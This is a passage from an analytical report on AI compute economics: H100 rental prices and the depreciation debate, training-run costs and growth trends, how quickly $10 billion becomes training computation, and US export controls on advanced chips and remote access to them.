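|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | $10,420 | $5,210 |
| Cost of capital | $1,560 | $1,560 |
| Building and electricity | $2,960 | $2,960 |
| Total | $14,940 | $9,730 |
| Break-even price per hour | $1.90 | $1.23 |

Doubling the chip's useful life from three years to six cuts the break-even price by about a third rather than half, because the other costs continue for as long as the chip runs. Electricity accounts for only about nine cents an hour, so cheaper power would lower the price only slightly. Idle time matters much more. If customers rented the six-year chip for only 60% of the year, its owner would have to charge $1.85 an hour to break even, almost as much as for the three-year chip.

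Hardware lifespan has the same effect on the cost of a whole site. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of GB200 servers costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing hardware lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. An owner that misjudges how long its chips will last could therefore misjudge its annual costs by billions of dollars.

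### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

The H100 has the longest price record of any recent accelerator, but its rental price at any given time depends on the terms. On-demand customers pay a posted hourly rate and can stop whenever they like. Spot customers rent leftover capacity at a price that moves with demand, and the provider can usually reclaim the chips. Customers on one-year contracts pay a negotiated price that is fixed for the term. Contracts account for most rental spending, and AI developers often sign for four or five years at prices that seldom become public.

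SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) introduced a public index of one-year contract prices, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a second index, which combines that survey with prices collected every hour from cloud companies and marketplaces and gives hyperscalers more weight. The ranges below cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis found, in dollars per H100 per hour.

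| Period | On demand | One-year contract | Composite index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | no figure | $2.70–3.40 | no figure |
| Second half of 2023 | no figure | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| October 2025 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
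| April 2026 | sold out | $2.10–2.70 | no figure |

The midpoint rental price for a one-year contract fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026. At the October price, an owner was losing money if it expected its chips to last three years but making a profit if it expected six. By March, it was making a profit under either assumption.

The composite index stayed almost flat while contract prices rose by nearly 40%. Providers tend to leave on-demand prices unchanged for months, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price changes. Posted prices alone therefore didn't show the start of the shortage.

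Rents kept rising after the spring. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found in October that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, based on prices from the data company Ornn, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, while the median advertised price that week was $3.53. The two measures cover different rentals, so the gap between them doesn't show the usual discount from advertised prices.

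H100 rents rose, which is unusual for a chip that has been on sale since 2022. Analysts had expected them to collapse as Blackwell chips, which compute more cheaply, became widely available, but demand grew faster than supply. AI agents that write software use far more computation than chatbots do, and Anthropic's annualized revenue nearly tripled in a quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. Customers who couldn't get Blackwell chips took older ones, and developers renewed their H100 contracts, so few H100s came back onto the market. By the spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

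Expensive memory also pushed up rents indirectly. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and that some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. Chips already installed became more valuable as a result.

H200 rents rose 160% from January to October, more than four times the percentage increase in H100 rents. The two chips have the same processor, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. H200 rents probably rose faster because of the growth of inference, since a chip with more memory can run larger models and serve more users at once.

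Some of the organizations that publish these prices have a stake in the market. SemiAnalysis helps developers find chips to rent and sells more detailed data to investors. Ornn arranges rentals, and a16z's crypto fund led an investment in it in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. But contract surveys, completed rentals and Ornn's data all show higher rents than in 2025, so the direction of the change is fairly certain.

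A futures market would let developers fix their future rents without signing a long contract. CME, the American exchange company, had planned to open one for H100 and B200 rents on October 5, but the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates such markets, extended its review to November 9. Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026) explains that the regulator is examining whether the market is large enough and its prices reliable enough. Both doubts are reasonable because most deals in the market are private.

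### The dispute over useful life

Critics argue that the big cloud companies assume their chips will last too long. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, pointed out that Google and Microsoft had lengthened the assumed life from three years to six, and Meta from three to five and a half. According to coai, he estimated that these longer lives would understate depreciation by $176 billion through 2028. An owner that assumes six years for the H100 in the example records $5,210 less in costs each year than one that assumes three. If it then retires the chip after three years, it has to write off the remaining $15,600 at once.

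The critics' best precedent is Bitcoin mining. Miners wrote off their machines over five years, although newer machines made them uneconomic after about 16 months, according to *Depreciation* (2025) on DSHR's Blog, whose author was at Nvidia when the company started. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), on the same blog, argues that AI chips will also lose value much faster than straight-line depreciation implies.

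The comparison with Bitcoin mining is imperfect because all miners compete for the same fixed supply of new coins, so each faster machine directly reduces what the older ones earn. An H100 does as much useful work after faster chips arrive as it did before, and its rent falls only if there are enough new chips to satisfy demand.

Nvidia answered Burry in November 2025, when Kress said that A100 chips shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization today", as quoted in Blockworks' *Friday charts*. Critics reply, correctly, that a chip can be busy and still earn too little. In the H100 example, the building and electricity cost $0.38 an hour, so an owner that has already paid for the chip gains by renting it out at any price above that. At $0.50 an hour, the chip would be fully used but would recover very little of its purchase price.

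Rents are therefore better evidence than utilization, and in 2026 they supported the longer lives. a16z found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9 to 143% higher than a six-year straight line would predict. SemiAnalysis's contract prices for the H100 provide a check that doesn't depend on Ornn. A six-year line that starts at $3.05 in early 2023 falls to about $1.78 in October 2025 and $1.53 in April 2026, while the actual midpoints were $1.70 and $2.40. Rents were thus slightly below the line when Burry and others raised the issue in late 2025, and 57% above it half a year later.

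MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* (2026) is more cautious about the same recovery. It argues that old chips held their value because coding agents such as Claude Code created new demand in 2026, and that cloud companies can't know whether something similar will happen again in a few years. Tunguz (2026) saw a warning in the price gap between the B200 and the older H200, which widened from $0.28 an hour in November 2025 to $1.80 the following spring. But between January and October, H200 rents rose by a larger percentage than B200 rents, so the older chip regained some of its relative value.

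Old chips also compete with newer ones for electricity. Where power is scarce, an owner may retire a working chip to make room for one that earns more per kilowatt. During a chip shortage, owners have few replacements to install, so they keep running their H100s. If chips became plentiful before power did, owners would have reason to replace their older hardware quickly.

A developer on a long take-or-pay contract bears much of this risk, because it could be left paying far more than the market price for old chips. Lenders could still lose money if the developer fails, and Sachwert Magazin reports that banks and investors increasingly doubt how long chips can serve as collateral. Lenders who accept a chip as collateral for only three years will want to be repaid within three years, which makes each year of capacity more expensive for a developer without a strong credit rating.

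A six-year life now looks reasonable for chips bought in 2023, because they are already more than halfway through it and memory makers expect the shortage to last into 2028. The evidence for a six-year life is much weaker for chips bought in 2026. They would have to earn rent until 2032 while competing with several newer generations and the output of all the factories now under construction.

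## How quickly a budget becomes training computation

A developer's budget determines how much training it can afford, but the timing depends on whether it already has chips on the way and how fast the world's chip supply grows.

### What a training run costs

A training run uses up only part of its hardware's useful life. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each run for the value that the hardware lost while the run lasted, which is its amortized cost. They started from the purchase price of the chips, servers and network, and assumed that this hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips come out. Their approximation is:

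amortized hardware cost ≈ value of the chips when training starts × (hours of training ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and a continuous loss rate of 0.32 adds up to a 28% loss over a year. Electricity is an additional cost.

In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s train for 100 days, which is 240 million chip-hours and 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. At $31,250 per chip, including its share of the server and network, the formula gives a hardware cost of about $280 million, and electricity adds about $20 million. The run costs about a tenth of the cluster's $3.1 billion purchase price because the chips keep more than 90% of their value after 100 days.

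The gap was even wider for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $800 million to buy, while the final training run cost $40 million in lost hardware value and electricity. The amortized figure is useful for comparing runs, but a developer can't start a run until somebody has paid for the whole cluster.

Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training computation when they were released. From 2016, the cost of a training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9). As a check, they repeated the estimates using cloud rental prices for the same chips. Costs were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, by a factor of 2.5 a year. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimate for any single model. However, it rises to a factor of about 3 a year without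 the models trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost outsiders have to guess because Google didn't sell them.

Cottier and colleagues recommend the amortized method over cloud prices because large developers own their chips or negotiate private rates. That advice looks weaker in 2026, because the method assumes that chips lose value steadily, but H100 rents rose that year. An owner that trains on its own chips also gives up the rent it could have collected. At $2.74 an hour, the October 2026 price of completed rentals, the chip-hours in the example would cost about $660 million, more than twice the amortized figure.

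Epoch AI has since extended the list of estimates, in 2023 dollars. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Cost of final run | Cost per 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | about $6 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $1.9 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $0.6 million |
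| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $1.3 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | $1.0 million |

Gemini looks cheap partly because the estimate is based on a value for Google's TPUs well below the price of a comparable Nvidia chip. xAI's Grok 4 is the largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate.

### Staff, experiments and final runs

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. They assumed that experiments and failed attempts brought total computation to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named in each model's paper, guessed how much of their time each had given, and applied typical pay at AI companies.

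Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The staff figure includes shares in the company, and falls to about 19–33% without them. The 49% is for Gemini Ultra and is probably too high, because Google's paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

Later evidence suggests that experiments take much more computing than Cottier and colleagues assumed. Based on the shares Denain and Wu found, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent 4 to 10 times as much on computing for R&D as on their final runs. This range isn't quite comparable with Cottier and colleagues' because Denain and Wu counted all of a company's R&D. MiniMax's share for final runs, the highest of the three, depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, that share falls to about 12%, close to the other two.

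Serving customers takes another large part. OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took about a tenth of R&D spending, as in 2024, they accounted for about 5% of what OpenAI spent on computing. A developer can therefore make its largest run several times bigger without acquiring more chips, if it is willing to divert computing from experiments or customers.

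### How the trends fit together

Epoch AI now estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, though it gives no period or method for the figure. Growth in training computation should equal growth in spending multiplied by growth in computation per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, so training computation should grow by a factor of about 5.2 (3.5 × 1.49). This is close to the 5-fold yearly growth it reports for the computation used to train frontier language models.

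The match is partly luck, because the 5-fold trend starts in 2020 and the price-performance trend only in 2023. In the table, cost grew about 2.9 times a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4, and computation about 4.2 times. These rates also fit together (2.9 × 1.49 is 4.3), but both are lower. Total spending on computing by individual companies grew at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, it was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic in late 2026.

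Supply grows more slowly. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI found them statistically insignificant and thinks they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

Some of the chips sold are not yet in service. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of those were running at that point if chips take one quarter to go into service, or 12 million if they take two.

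If the largest run grows 5-fold each year and supply 2.5-fold, the run's share of supply doubles every year. At 40% utilization, Grok 4's computation would occupy about 146,000 H100s for 100 days. In mid-2025 the world had roughly 9 million H100-equivalents running, working back from the 16 million at year-end and Epoch AI's estimate that the total tripled that year. A run of that size therefore took about 1.6% of world capacity for 100 days. Continuing both trends gives:

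| Middle of | Share of world capacity needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.6% |
| 2026 | 3% |
| 2027 | 6% |
| 2028 | 13% |
| 2029 | 26% |
| 2030 | 51% |
| 2031 | all of it |

If world capacity kept tripling each year, as it did in 2025, the last line would come roughly two years later. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would delay it by another year.

A single developer would run out of chips much sooner. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. With an eighth of world capacity, a developer on the 5-fold trend would need a quarter of its chips for one training run in mid-2026 and all of them in mid-2028.

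Developers can postpone this by taking a larger share of supply, and they have been doing so. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. Their growth then has to slow to the rate at which the industry adds chips, unless the industry speeds up. Sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a level that Epoch AI thinks could be $1 trillion in 2027.

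Epoch AI's trends page says that its growth trends "appear set to continue through 2030". This seems optimistic for training computation, because if the trend continued, a single run in mid-2030 would need half the world's chips for more than three months.

### Did fivefold growth continue in 2026?

Outsiders cannot be sure how fast training computation is growing, because the leading developers rarely disclose how much they use. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, but this covers only the models whose computation Epoch AI could estimate. Epoch AI says it has had little data on closed frontier models since early 2025.

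The best-known departure from the trend is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the computation of the one before. GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI instead trained it with less computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Because OpenAI had kept adding chips while its training runs stayed small, Epoch AI expected later models to return to the trend, "though perhaps not for long".

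Cluster sizes are another way to test these growth rates. If the largest training run grew 5-fold a year from Grok 4, it would reach about 4.8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Colossus 2 could just about do this if the whole site worked on one run for 100 days. At 4-fold growth, the run would reach 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would still take most of the site. OpenAI could come close to the higher figure by combining several sites. It had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected that number to roughly quadruple in 2026.

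The largest single data centers are gaining capacity more slowly than the trend in training computation requires. At the end of 2025, the largest could do just over 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month (Lee 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027, which is growth of about 3.4 times a year. Developers could make up the difference by training for longer or across several sites.

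However, Epoch AI thinks growth from longer training runs could end around 2027, because beyond a certain length a developer does better to wait and start with newer chips and methods.

H100 rents rose in 2026, so a developer that renewed its rental of these older chips got less computation per dollar than the year before.

Growth of about 4 times a year therefore seems a safer assumption for 2026 than 5 times. A developer had enough hardware for the faster rate only if it used a very large part of its fleet for one training run.

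### What $10 billion buys in 6, 12 and 24 months

Suppose two developers each receive $10 billion on December 1, 2026, and spend all of it on renting chips for training. At $2.74 per H100-hour, each can rent 3.65 billion chip-hours, or about 208,000 H100s for two years. At 40% utilization, those chips would perform 5.2 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the total used to train Grok 4.

One developer has a reservation with a cloud company whose chips and buildings are already on the way. The example assumes that these chips arrive in equal batches over 12 months. Anthropic's lease of more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs has a similar schedule. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy the systems, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). They expect to release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks are delivered, with around $24 billion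 paid out by summer 2027. Money was not the limiting factor, as lenders supplied $4.5 billion even without a guarantee from Broadcom, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt.

The other developer has no reservation, but its cloud company has a powered building. Given the waits for servers and installation estimated earlier, it starts after about 8½ to 14 months. For simplicity, the example assumes that its whole cluster starts at once. Both developers rent each chip for two years from the day it is switched on, so they eventually get the same amount of computation.

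| Total training computation, in units of 10^27 FLOP | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| If chips were available immediately | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| With a reservation | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Without a reservation, 8½-month wait | 0 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Without a reservation, 14-month wait | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

The developer with a reservation passes Grok 4's total after about 7 months, and the other after 11 to 16 months. By the end of the second year, the gap has narrowed in relative terms, though probably by less than these figures suggest, because they assume that the second cluster starts all at once. If its chips also arrived over 12 months, the second developer would have only 0.9 to 2.1 × 10^27 FLOP after two years. A developer that has to build on bare land would probably still have no training computation by then.

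These totals assume that the chips are used for training all the time. If the first developer used a tenth of its computation for final runs, as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024, its final runs over two years would total 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4's training alone. Newer chips would raise all the totals and lower utilization would reduce them, but their order would stay the same.

New money therefore adds capacity slowly. Even with a reservation, in the first six months the developer gets a quarter of the computation it would get if chips were available immediately. A developer might avoid the wait in one of three ways, depending on what kind of developer it is.

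### Moving chips from inference to training

A developer that already serves customers can switch some of its chips to training without waiting for deliveries or construction. OpenAI had about 870,000 H100-equivalents serving users at the end of 2025, with half its capacity on inference. Moving a quarter of them to training would have provided as many chips as the $10 billion in the example. If its fleet did quadruple in 2026, it could get the same number by moving about 6% of its inference chips.

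A developer that moves chips from serving customers to training loses the revenue they would have earned. Renting 208,000 H100s for 100 days at $2.74 an hour each costs about $1.4 billion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers gross margins of 40 to 80% for Anthropic's inference. At those margins, the chips would have earned between $2.3 billion and $6.8 billion from customers. Users who get slow answers or none may also move to a rival. A developer would probably accept these losses for a few months if it thought it was about to fall behind, but its lenders and cloud companies expect it to pay the rent from its sales.

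Developers can't switch all inference chips to training. Cloud companies run some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on their own services, and the developer may have no control over those machines. For OpenAI, this capacity could equal up to about a quarter of its own fleet. A large training run also needs chips with fast links between them, while inference can use smaller groups spread across many sites.

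Taking chips from experiments avoids losing customers, but the company would learn less about what to train next, so this also works only for a while.

Reassigning existing computing power to training lets the largest developers start a much larger run within weeks, whatever the state of the chip market. It doesn't help a new company with no customers, and it doesn't increase the total computing power available.

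### Outbidding other renters

A developer can also pay more for chips that someone else is using. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on computing reportedly doubled in one quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion, which bought more computing than any new data center could have supplied in that time.

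Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium. If the $15 billion covered only Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly twice the ordinary rate. The true price is lower because the deal also includes part of the second site.

Getting computation sooner could justify paying even $5.70. The $10 billion would rent 200,000 H100-equivalents for one year, providing 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP in six months and 2.5 × 10^27 in twelve. That is almost four times what the developer with the reservation has after six months, and nearly twice what it has after twelve. The whole $10 billion would then be spent, and it would have bought less than half as much computation as at the ordinary price.

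In principle, there were plenty of chips to bid for. The five best-supplied frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The 208,000 H100s in the example are just over 1% of the 16 million running at the time.

In practice, long contracts keep most of this capacity off the market. According to leaked figures reported in Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith*, Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of that. The commitments include $111 billion to Alphabet and $110 billion to Amazon. Another developer can use capacity under such a contract only if the holder agrees to give it up. xAI, which owned Colossus 1, apparently had less use for it than Anthropic did, but few other owners of 300,000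 chips are in that position.

Higher bids also can't increase the total supply of computing in the short run. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that some of the hyperscalers' nearly $700 billion of capital spending goes toward future capacity, such as leases and power contracts, and that even this record sum didn't buy enough computing to meet demand. When Anthropic took over Colossus 1, xAI lost that capacity for its own models. A rich developer can get more capacity within months by outbidding others, but across the industry this mainly raises the price.

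### More efficient algorithms

Better methods let a developer get the same ability from less computation, as OpenAI's 2025 models show. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model, but Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that he thinks the company considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5 then did better than GPT-4.5 with less training computation.

A developer that has to wait for chips benefits from methods that improve in the meantime. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after the 14-month wait in the example, the second developer would need only about 45% as much computation as at the start. It could reach Grok 4's level after about 15 months instead of 16. The saving in time is small because most of the delay is the wait for chips.

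Money doesn't reliably buy better methods, either. Researchers find them by running experiments, which also need chips. A company short of chips can instead copy what others have found. Denain and Wu expected these companies to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs, because they can skip much of the experimentation. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

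Efficiency gains that make inference cheaper have not yet freed chips, because usage has grown faster than costs have fallen, as Axios noted. Developers with plenty of chips can also use the same improved methods on larger training runs, so better algorithms help a developer with few chips match last year's models much more than they help it catch up with the current leaders.

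## US export controls on chips and on renting them

A developer outside the United States may need the US government's permission to get chips, even if it has the money, a building and a place in the queue. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for advanced accelerators. The rules also cover chips made abroad with US technology, so they apply to accelerators shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. BIS changed the rules in January, July and November 2026. An order can take most of a year to arrive, so the rules could easily change before delivery.

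### Which chips, buyers and uses need a license

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), the same measure that Epoch AI uses for its price-performance trend:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each operation

The H100's dense 16-bit rate is 989.4 trillion operations a second, so its TPP is 989.4 × 16, or about 15,800. Its 8-bit rate gives the same TPP.

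A data-center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a license for restricted destinations. Some slower chips need one too if they have a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimeters. Without the density test, a designer could stay under the TPP threshold by making smaller chips, and customers could buy more of them.

Whether a chip export needs a license depends on the buyer as well as the chip. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them. The rules treat Macau the same way. They also depend on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so selling to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany requires a license even though selling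 to a German company doesn't.

Finally, a permitted buyer in a permitted country may need a license because of what it will do with the chips. These end-use rules depend on what the exporter knows. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

An exporter that needs a license may still get one. BIS reviews some applications with a presumption of denial and others case by case. Much of what changed for China in 2026 was which of these standards applied, while the list of restricted chips stayed the same.

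### From the first controls to the reversals of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced accelerators, and computers containing them, in October 2022. That rule applied only to chips that were both fast and had fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, whose slower links kept it outside the rule. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, October 2023) replaced the link test with the TPP and density limits. It also began requiring licenses for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" based in China. Lawyers were arguing about that phrase three years later.

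Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,370, well under the limit. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's, so it is better at running models for users than its TPP indicates.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, as described in Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. Earlier rules had restricted finished accelerators, and the new rule made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own.

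Chinese designers could still try to have their processors made at foundries abroad. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip was a restricted data-center chip. The exceptions were chips whose designer BIS had cleared and chips that acceptable evidence showed to be something else.

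The much broader AI Diffusion Rule, issued the same month, required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for 18 allies and partners and a cap on the total for many other countries. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced private models' weights, the numbers that a training run produces.

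BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the new administration said it would replace the rule, but it took a year and a half to do so. Policy on the H20 also changed direction in 2025. The government first imposed a license requirement, which led to Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge, but by autumn it was allowing limited sales.

### How scarcity became a licensing test

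Until January 2026, BIS presumed it would deny any application to sell an H200 in China. A rule effective January 15, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule lists the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits seem designed around those two, since the MI325X has a TPP of 20,919. The table uses TPP figures from the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Its last column applies to the November rule on rented computing.

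| Accelerator | TPP | Case-by-case review for China | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | yes | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | yes | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | no | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | no | 223 |

A chip qualifies only if it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so designers can't create a new one to fit just under the limits. The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users inside China or Macau. Exports from any other country still face a presumption of denial, so accelerators made in Taiwan must first go through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for its data center in another country also faces a presumption of denial.

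Three of the conditions concern supply. The exporter must provide data showing that:

- the sale will not delay any existing or new order from a US customer for use in the United States, for any of the exporter's advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times"
- it will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or more advanced chips for US users
- total exports of the product to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be no more than half of what US customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale

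Under the cap, a company that had shipped 1 million H200s to US customers could export up to 500,000 to China. Chips that US companies install in their data centers abroad don't count toward the million. The cap almost stops growing once US customers move to newer chips.

The condition on delays could be much stricter, because it covers all the exporter's advanced chips. Those 500,000 H200s would contain about 70 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, enough for roughly 245,000 B300s. If memory limits production and American customers are waiting for B300s, the Chinese order delays their chips. The foundry condition raises the same problem, because TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips on the same family of production lines. In August 2026 Nvidia had parts for only about 85% of the demand its customers forecast for the following year. A strict reading of the rule would then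 have allowed few exports beyond chips already in stock or chips made from parts that no American order could use.

The rule doesn't define "normal lead times", so it is unclear how strict the condition is. Complete AI servers took 32 to 52 weeks to deliver in 2026. If BIS treats that as normal, an American customer that waits 45 weeks has not been delayed, and sales to China can continue. If normal means the shorter waits before the shortage, nearly every American order is already late. Under the first reading, the test could become easier to pass as waiting times grow, which is presumably the opposite of what the rule is meant to do.

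Nvidia decides privately which customers get scarce chips first, so only Nvidia can tell whether an American order would have arrived sooner without a Chinese one. BIS says it will routinely confirm the certifications by whatever methods it considers appropriate.

If chips were in surplus, exporters would easily meet both the delay and foundry conditions. China's legal access to these chips therefore depends partly on how long American customers are waiting for chips, as well as on the security risk.

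The exporter must also rule out military uses and users, describe the buyer's physical security and list any customers from China or seven other places who will use the chips remotely. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to pass on models trained on them to anyone not named in the application. BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year, and it can still refuse any of them.

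### Renting chips in another country

Until November, most companies thought a Chinese company that couldn't buy a Blackwell chip could rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which restricts such rentals, took effect on November 19. It uses the terms "Super Intelligence" and "SI" throughout, which a presidential order has substituted for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in US rules.

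An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data center that gives, or will give, companies based in Group D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (the sum over all the chips involved). That threshold equals 758 H100s, or five of Nvidia's GB200 racks. The rule covers data centers in any foreign country, including close allies.

The threshold of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At $31,250 each, including their share of the servers and network, that many H100s cost about $24 million. They draw about a megawatt, whereas in its May 2025 guidance BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. Running for 100 days at 40% utilization, they would do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of what it took to train GPT-4. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has about 2,000 times as much capacity. A company that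 rents a frontier-scale cluster will far exceed the threshold, and many that rent much smaller clusters will exceed it too.

Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings, because it applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would then have 7,000 chips for experiments or for serving users, though it couldn't easily use them together for one training run without linking the sites.

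The threshold is less clear when a data center has several Chinese customers. Katten describes it as applying to computing for "a" company from a restricted country, while WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a total for all such companies. On Katten's reading, a data center could let five unrelated Chinese customers use 700 H100s each without a license. On WilmerHale's reading, it would need a license for even two such customers.

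The rule also covers indirect access. According to an explanation quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The operator of a data center in Japan with only Japanese customers might therefore have to ask what those customers do with its chips.

To show that it didn't know of a restricted use, the chip seller must get details of how the data center screens its own customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, and the seller must resolve the problem before shipping. Dell or Nvidia must therefore check its customers' customers, whose names a cloud company would normally keep secret.

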